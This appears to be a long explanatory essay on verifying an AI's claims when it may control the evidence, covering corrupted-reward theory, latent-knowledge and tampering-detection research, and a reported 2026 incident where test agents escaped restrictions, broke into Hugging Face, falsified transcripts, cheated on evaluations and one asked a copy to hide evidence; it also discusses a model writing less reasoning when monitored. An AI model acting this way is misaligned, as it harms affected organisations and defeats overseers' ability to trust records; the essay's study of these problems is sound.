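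If she started as low as 10% because the AI had a clean record for years, and that record came through the same channels, the limit already applied to it. She can't use that record to set her starting odds and then treat this year's readings as a fresh test.

### Learning from signals that may be corrupt

Researchers have studied a similar problem in which the learner is a machine. In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to get more of it. In one well-known experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets. It earned a high reward but lost every race, because the reward didn't accurately measure what the designers wanted.

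*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of each situation, or "state", from the reward the agent observes there. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, so the robot observes the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead. But the reward for baking could be the false one, and the robot can't tell which is false without further information.

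They proved a theorem about agents in this position. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and an agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best strategy for the world it is actually in. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, then:

worst-case regret of any strategy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst strategy

The proof pairs each world with its opposite. If a state's true reward is 0.8 in one world, it is 0.2 in the other, and the corruption in the opposite world makes the agent observe the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, a strategy that earns 70 in one world earns 30 in the other, so no strategy can do well in both.

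Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Their second result is more discouraging. Even agents that know that only a few states are corrupt, and treat the observed reward merely as evidence about the true one, can do almost as badly as possible in some worlds if they cannot find out which states are corrupt. Both theorems cover worst cases and don't show that agents usually fail this badly.

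The remedy they propose is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is standing there, with its sensor already short-circuited. Under what they call decoupled feedback, it might learn about the shower while it was in the kitchen, from a person's evaluation or from a story about robots and showers. If at most q states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each state in one of these ways:

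- from at least one state that is known to be safe from corruption
- from more than 2q different states

With more than 2q observations, the agent can take a majority vote. If at most three sources are corrupt and seven report on the shower, at least four of them are right and agree with each other.

The same rule works for an inspector with ten meters. If sound meters never err, a majority vote gives her the right answer as long as at most four meters are corrupt, even if the AI chose which four. If the AI controls either all of the meters or none, all ten could be corrupt, and the vote is useless. She then needs an outside channel, meaning a source she knows is safe. Everitt and colleagues note that, without some such assumption, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every source is consistently corrupt.

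They also studied an agent that chooses at random among states with fairly high observed rewards instead of heading for the highest. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, because the agent will usually land on a good one. But the agent doesn't learn which rewards are false, so this approach is less useful to someone who needs to know whether a particular site is over its limit.

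### Asking the AI what it knows

If the AI knows how many chips it is using, the simplest solution would be to get it to say so honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a model to do this when nobody can check its answers. The report, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the source of the example of the diamond in the vault.

The predictor is the part of the AI that predicts the camera's footage. Many of the actions the AI considers are too complicated to follow, so people can't tell from the predicted footage whether the diamond is safe or somebody has replaced it with a fake.

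The predictor may have the missing information, because it apparently has to take tampering into account to predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it remained honest in cases they didn't understand.

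The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into terms that people use. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

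In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. When the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. Nothing in the training favors the translator. If the people who label the training examples ever make mistakes, the training favors the simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

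A human simulator's answers give an inspector no new evidence, however much the AI knows. Each answer depends only on what she can already see, so once she has taken the displays into account, its likelihood ratio is 1. If every display at a data center shows 95,000 chips, the simulator's answer will be 95,000, and the inspector may mistake this for confirmation from a well-informed source.

Researchers tried to find a training method that would always produce the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator sometimes gives different answers about situations that look identical on camera. But a reporter could earn the same reward by adding randomness to its answers.

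Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors too, but they didn't want to depend on them. Adding sensors might stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated AI, and it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. ARC later pointed out that some tampering might escape every sensor. It also considered making sensors so numerous and hard to attack that doing the job properly would be easier than faking it. That might work for quite a long time, but it would depend on people staying stronger than AI systems that were always looking for a way around the sensors.

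### Telling real successes from faked ones

People might not need the AI's answer if they could see why it expects a certain reading. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed this approach. Researchers would collect many cases in which the diamond certainly stayed in the vault and find out what inside the predictor normally makes it predict a picture of a diamond. The explanation might be that the predictor represents a stable object that reflects light into the camera. If a robber swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture would stay the same, but that explanation would no longer hold. A detector could then flag the case even if nobody understood how the robber had made the swap.

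Inspectors could likewise ask whether the AI expects a power meter to read 90 megawatts because about 90,000 chips will be running or for some other reason. The Center acknowledged that it had not yet adequately defined an "explanation". Such a detector could also raise false alarms about harmless changes, such as a new cooling system that altered how a site reached its usual power use.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested simpler detectors. They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether something had gone well. When all the measurements indicate success, the example is a "real positive" if they are right and a "fake positive" if they are wrong. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector has to use the model to tell real positives from fake ones without ever being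 told which are which.

The four sets cover quite different situations:

- In the diamond set, each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a list that represents a vault. The measurements check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in a description of the vault.
- In the stories, an AI has to reach a profit target. Sometimes it plans to make the money, and sometimes it plans to fool the auditor, who checks the bank's website, calls the bank and goes through the transactions. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find.
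- In the text set, a language model revises a passage according to a list of conditions. The detector has to work out whether one condition held, although other conditions could leave similar traces in the revised passage.
- In the programming set, a function passes all its tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

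The detectors learn partly from a "trusted" set of easier examples in which the measurements are always right. The diamond set had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and one in ten of the untrusted examples was a fake positive. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%. Roger and colleagues also trained a detector on the true answers, and its score is a rough upper limit for any method.

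One of the more successful methods used failed attempts at tampering. When some measurements indicate success and others don't, something like tampering has probably occurred. The researchers trained a detector to recognize the model's internal activity in these inconsistent cases, hoping it would find similar signs when all the measurements were wrong together. This method did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. On the text set, it clearly beat simple methods but fell far short of the detector trained on the true answers.

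On the diamond set, four methods did better than the simple ones. The paper is inconsistent about how much better: according to its discussion, none came close to the detector trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did. On the programming set, no method closed much of the gap, and the simple methods did better than the specialized ones. On the stories, some simple methods did worse than guessing, meaning they tended to rate the AI's deceptions as more genuine than its real successes.

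These results are encouraging but weak evidence about an AI that wants to deceive people. The researchers created the mismatches instead of training an AI to tamper, and they consider the diamond set their least realistic. Their models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The detectors also needed a trusted set to begin with. In the compute-cap example, that would mean cases in which inspectors had counted the chips themselves or were sure that the AI had not yet gained control of the meters. So the method still needs an outside channel, though it can extend what people learn from one.

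The later paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a wide variety of detectors on "quirky" models, which are trained to make mistakes in particular contexts. The detectors compared a model's internal activity in new situations with its activity in training, and flagged large differences. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. An inspector therefore couldn't assume that a detector that passed one kind of test would also recognize a hidden data center.

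### Whether an AI's internal states are an outside channel

An AI's internal states are the numbers it computes while producing an answer or action. They seem promising as evidence because an AI can control its words more easily than the computations that produce them. If it is hiding 50,000 chips, some part of it presumably has to keep track of where they are and which records to change. An inspector who could read that information wouldn't need the AI to be honest.

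Recent experiments suggest that a model's internal signals can contain information that its answers leave out. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 language models as they wrote. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, rose in every model after the change, yet almost none of the models said that anyone had tampered with their output. When a model did mention the anomaly, it gave an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke, or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing the change.

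This is some evidence for checking more than a model's own statements. But a rise in surprisal shows only that something unusual happened, not what it was. The models also had no apparent reason to conceal the tampering, so their failure to report it is weak evidence about deliberate lying. An inspector would need much more specific information, from a system that might be trying to hide it.

An AI's internal states can be an outside channel only if the AI doesn't control how they are recorded. If it runs the computers that copy its states and send them to the inspector, it can alter the copy just as it can alter a meter reading. People would have to record the states with equipment that the AI can't reach. They would also have to know that they were recording the right system. A company might give them the states of one copy of the AI while another copy, running on undeclared chips, worked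 to hide those chips.

Even a faithful recording of the AI's states is a long list of numbers that people need some way to interpret. They can use a detector, but they have to calibrate it on cases where they know the facts. If developers then penalize the AI in training whenever the detector flags a state, they may teach it to produce states that the detector misses, and so unintentionally give it some control over this channel.

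The AI's internal states may also lack the information an examiner needs. ARC illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a for every a you pick, n is probably prime. All primes pass, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The test gives the right remainder in both cases without determining whether n is prime. Similarly, an AI might predict a reassuring meter reading without representing whether the meter was accurate. Inspecting its internal states wouldn't help, because they wouldn't contain that information.

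ARC's author guessed that there was about a 20% chance that a general theorem could rule out cases in which two clearly different causes produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. This estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the theorem would have to cover every possible case, and the author didn't know of any case like this. Mathematicians eventually found better tests for prime numbers. An AI that deliberately hid chips would have to represent the difference between the real number of chips and the number it displayed, so the problem is more serious for accidental tampering than for planned concealment.

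Suppose, again with invented figures, that people solve these problems well enough to build a detector that catches 70% of hidden violations and gives a false alarm at 5% of compliant sites. The absence of an alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32. Combined with the readings from the ten meters under common control, it would lower the chance of a violation from 5.3% to about 1.7%, provided the AI couldn't interfere with the detector. A reliable inspector's count might lower the chance further, but the detector could work every day and at many sites at once. If the AI could alter the detector's output perfectly whenever it could alter the meters, the chance would stay at about 5.3%.

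## How far today's AI systems fit the comparison

No AI system runs the world's meters, satellites and telephone lines, as the AI in the compute-cap example does. But AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands on computers, have already altered some of the records people use to find out what the agents did. People also use AI to read such records, because nobody has time to read them all. Both happened in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

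### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score. In doing so, they got into Hugging Face's internal systems between July 11 and July 13.

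Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to separate suspicious events in its security logs from routine ones, and the pattern of suspicious events revealed the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face used AI to piece together more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. So people were relying on an AI to read the logs. It wasn't the AI under investigation, but Hugging Face couldn't have been sure of that at the time.

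OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to its technical report on the incident, the first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents taking the same software test, and the people on call decided they didn't need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, then resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling that alert did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

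On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on July 20, while investigating what they had done to its network. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

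Hugging Face's records came closest to an outside channel, but the agents had gained administrator-level control of some of its machines, and an intruder with that much control can often change logs. The match between the two companies' records is better evidence, because both companies were very unlikely to find the same stolen keys unless OpenAI's agents were involved, and the people who compared the records dealt with each other directly.

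Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack shows why such matching is useful. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. The agents could have altered these logs, but Hugging Face compared them with the logs from its own platform, so it did not have to take them on trust.

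### What outside investigators could examine

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

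OpenAI supplied all of the investigators' transcripts, about 1,300 in total, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this might leave things out, it gave them a much larger set. To test whether that set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. An inspector could check shipping records the same way, by picking chips off the racks at random and looking for each one in the files.

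At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had made on purpose. In one of them, a command that should have printed a certain word appears to have printed a different one. The false entries found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery might not have been detectable from the transcript. They also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages, because OpenAI copied the message board only on July 20, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it.

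The agents were apparently trying to deceive an automated grader, not people. They thought the grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. This is much like ARC's story of the diamond, in which an AI that is only trying to produce the right camera image ends up deceiving the owner too.

On the degrees of control described earlier, these agents had gained control of the instruments, but only in some places and briefly. They could falsify parts of the record of their own actions. They had little control over Hugging Face's staff, the nine OpenAI researchers the investigators interviewed, or the investigators' ability to return for more data.

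The investigators' method brings the case closer to the philosophers' scenarios. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), each longer than the complete works of Shakespeare, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

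GPT-5.6 Sol was thus both a suspect and the investigators' main assistant. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they "cannot rule out" that there were some and aren't confident they would have caught them. Their main finding, that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, doesn't depend much on Sol's honesty, because Hugging Face's records also show the attack. Their account of why the agents did it is less secure. People could check it by having an unrelated model read a sample of the same transcripts, as Hugging Face did with its logs. That check would be only partly independent, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

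### A test score that depends on how people count cheating

A test is also a channel, and a model that cheats can alter what the test reports. METR often measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model under the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

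| How METR treated the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None, since the estimate is beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating as failure. It is too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on. It could also be too high, because METR may have missed some of the cheating and counted it as success.

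METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI shared. The trend comes from many models and several organizations, so GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have altered it. But a model that cheats on METR's tests might also cheat on the tests behind OpenAI's scores.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one way, because if OpenAI could detect and report bad behavior this obvious, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. But METR said it might worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared included a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

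About ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to behave much better. A test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face breach gave models difficult or impossible tasks and the opportunity to go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This counts in Astra's favor, since a model that had only learned to hide would have had to avoid detection every time. The evidence would be stronger if people could tell whether Astra recognized the test. METR had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and thought that ruling out improved evasion would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

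### Companies' evidence about their own research

Some facts about AI are hard to learn from outside the companies that build it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argues that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that people need evidence from inside the companies to find out.

Evidence from inside a company can still be poor. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited earlier research showing that people find it hard to answer this kind of question accurately.

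In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research, with ratings produced by its own models. This is a mild case of an AI supplying the evidence about itself. A model that rates thousands of pieces of work may well be more consistent than busy employees who have to guess. But if it tends to overrate the contributions of models like itself, adding more ratings won't correct the error, just as adding meters under common control did little for the inspector. Anthropic's staff can check the ratings against the underlying work if they choose to, but the public has to rely on the company. Outsiders could address this by choosing a random sample of the work and having people rate it without seeing the model's scores. The METR review suggests that those people would also need better questions.

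### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before acting, which researchers call a chain of thought. Companies have other models scan this text for signs of trouble. In the July incident, the text was often remarkably frank, though it might seem no more trustworthy than anything else the AI says. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Even agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

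Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this indifference in training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize what models write in their chains of thought. Penalizing suspicious reasoning could teach models to hide it, and the same is true of internal states that a detector flags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company reviewed the reasoning from its training runs and found that unauthorized communication between agents had been increasing. The evidence existed before the breach, but OpenAI found the pattern only afterwards, using monitors it had improved in hindsight.

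This channel became less informative with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models," according to Gizmodo. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write much less of its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers told the model to try. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text and thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

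Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the model's reasoning steps are not in natural language, so a monitor that reads text would miss them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first news report about the design had caused undue alarm. But Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, shared the concern about monitoring, writing that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now" (quoted in The Stack).

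OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that it breaks rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be true, but people would normally support such a claim partly by reading the model's reasoning, and they now learn less from reading it. If two models behave equally well in tests, people have better evidence about the one whose reasoning they can follow.

A chain of thought is not strictly an outside channel, because the model that writes it can write something else. It was useful because models had little reason or ability to change it, but Astra's results suggest that the ability is growing. People still have records of what the model does, such as the files it opens and the messages it sends. These records can be reliable if the company keeps them on systems the model can't reach, though the July transcripts show that this takes some care.

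### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The pledges were only a few weeks old in early October, and they don't provide an outside channel until evaluators are at work with enough access to notice problems. METR's two investigations at OpenAI give some idea of what that access would have to include.

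In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish them. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In August, OpenAI chose the dates the Hugging Face investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behavior had arisen in training. METR had earlier said that a full investigation should include both the origins of the misbehavior and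 the adequacy of the company's remedies. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of that scope could take weeks or months.

METR took no payment for the August work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but investigators who rely on companies to invite them back have a reason to be lenient.

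Embedded evaluators could avoid some of these problems if they had a right to stay and could pull records directly. Even without special equipment, they would have an advantage over a remote inspector because they could talk to staff in person and see which systems the records came from. But they would probably still have to ask an AI to read the transcripts, because there would be over a thousand, each longer than Shakespeare's complete works.

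### Fabricated recordings

A transcript is a kind of recording, and philosophers have argued for some years about what happens when recordings become easy to fake. Most of this debate concerns deepfakes, which are realistic videos or sound recordings made with AI.

Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), argues that recordings support our trust in what people tell us, even when nobody plays them. A recording can correct a false report, and the possibility that one exists makes people more careful about what they say. A politician who might have been on camera has a reason not to lie about her speech. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a fake, both benefits shrink.

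At least 20% of the July agents whose transcripts the investigators studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, because they expected a grader to read them. Rini's point about careful testimony holds only if the speaker finds it easier to tell the truth than to alter the recording.

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes do harm by reducing the information that videos carry, including genuine ones. A video carries information about an event if people are more likely to see such a video when the event happened than when it didn't, and fakes make the video more likely when it didn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has broken its agreement, and she then sees a video of workers unloading undeclared chips. If the AI has broken the agreement, there is a 50% chance that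 such a video would turn up. If it hasn't, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody would fake one. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.001 = 500, so the video raises the chance of a violation to about 98%. If fakes become common enough to raise that 0.1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10, and the same video raises the chance to only about 53%. This can happen without anybody believing a fake, and an AI that had broken the agreement could benefit from fakes it had no part in making.

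Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks the more catastrophic predictions are mistaken. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), he points out that people have manipulated photographs since photography began. He argues that people could still rely on recordings because of social norms about how to make, edit and share them. A newspaper that publishes a doctored picture loses its reputation, and a court asks who has handled the evidence. On this view, deepfakes are part of a wider social problem about how people organize the sharing of knowledge, and people who look only for technical fixes miss most of it.

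Fallis's calculation is compatible with this. The 5% chance of a fake applies to a video of unknown origin. If the inspector knows who filmed the video and has reason to trust that person, the chance may be close to 0.1% again. The transcripts from July also partly support Habgood-Coote. They remained useful although some were partly false, because the investigators asked where they had come from, compared them with the message board, and went back for more when the set looked incomplete.

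But these practices depend on whether people can reach each other and find out who made a recording. In the compute-cap example, a voice on the telephone may be an imitation, so a reporter would have to visit a witness to confirm a video.
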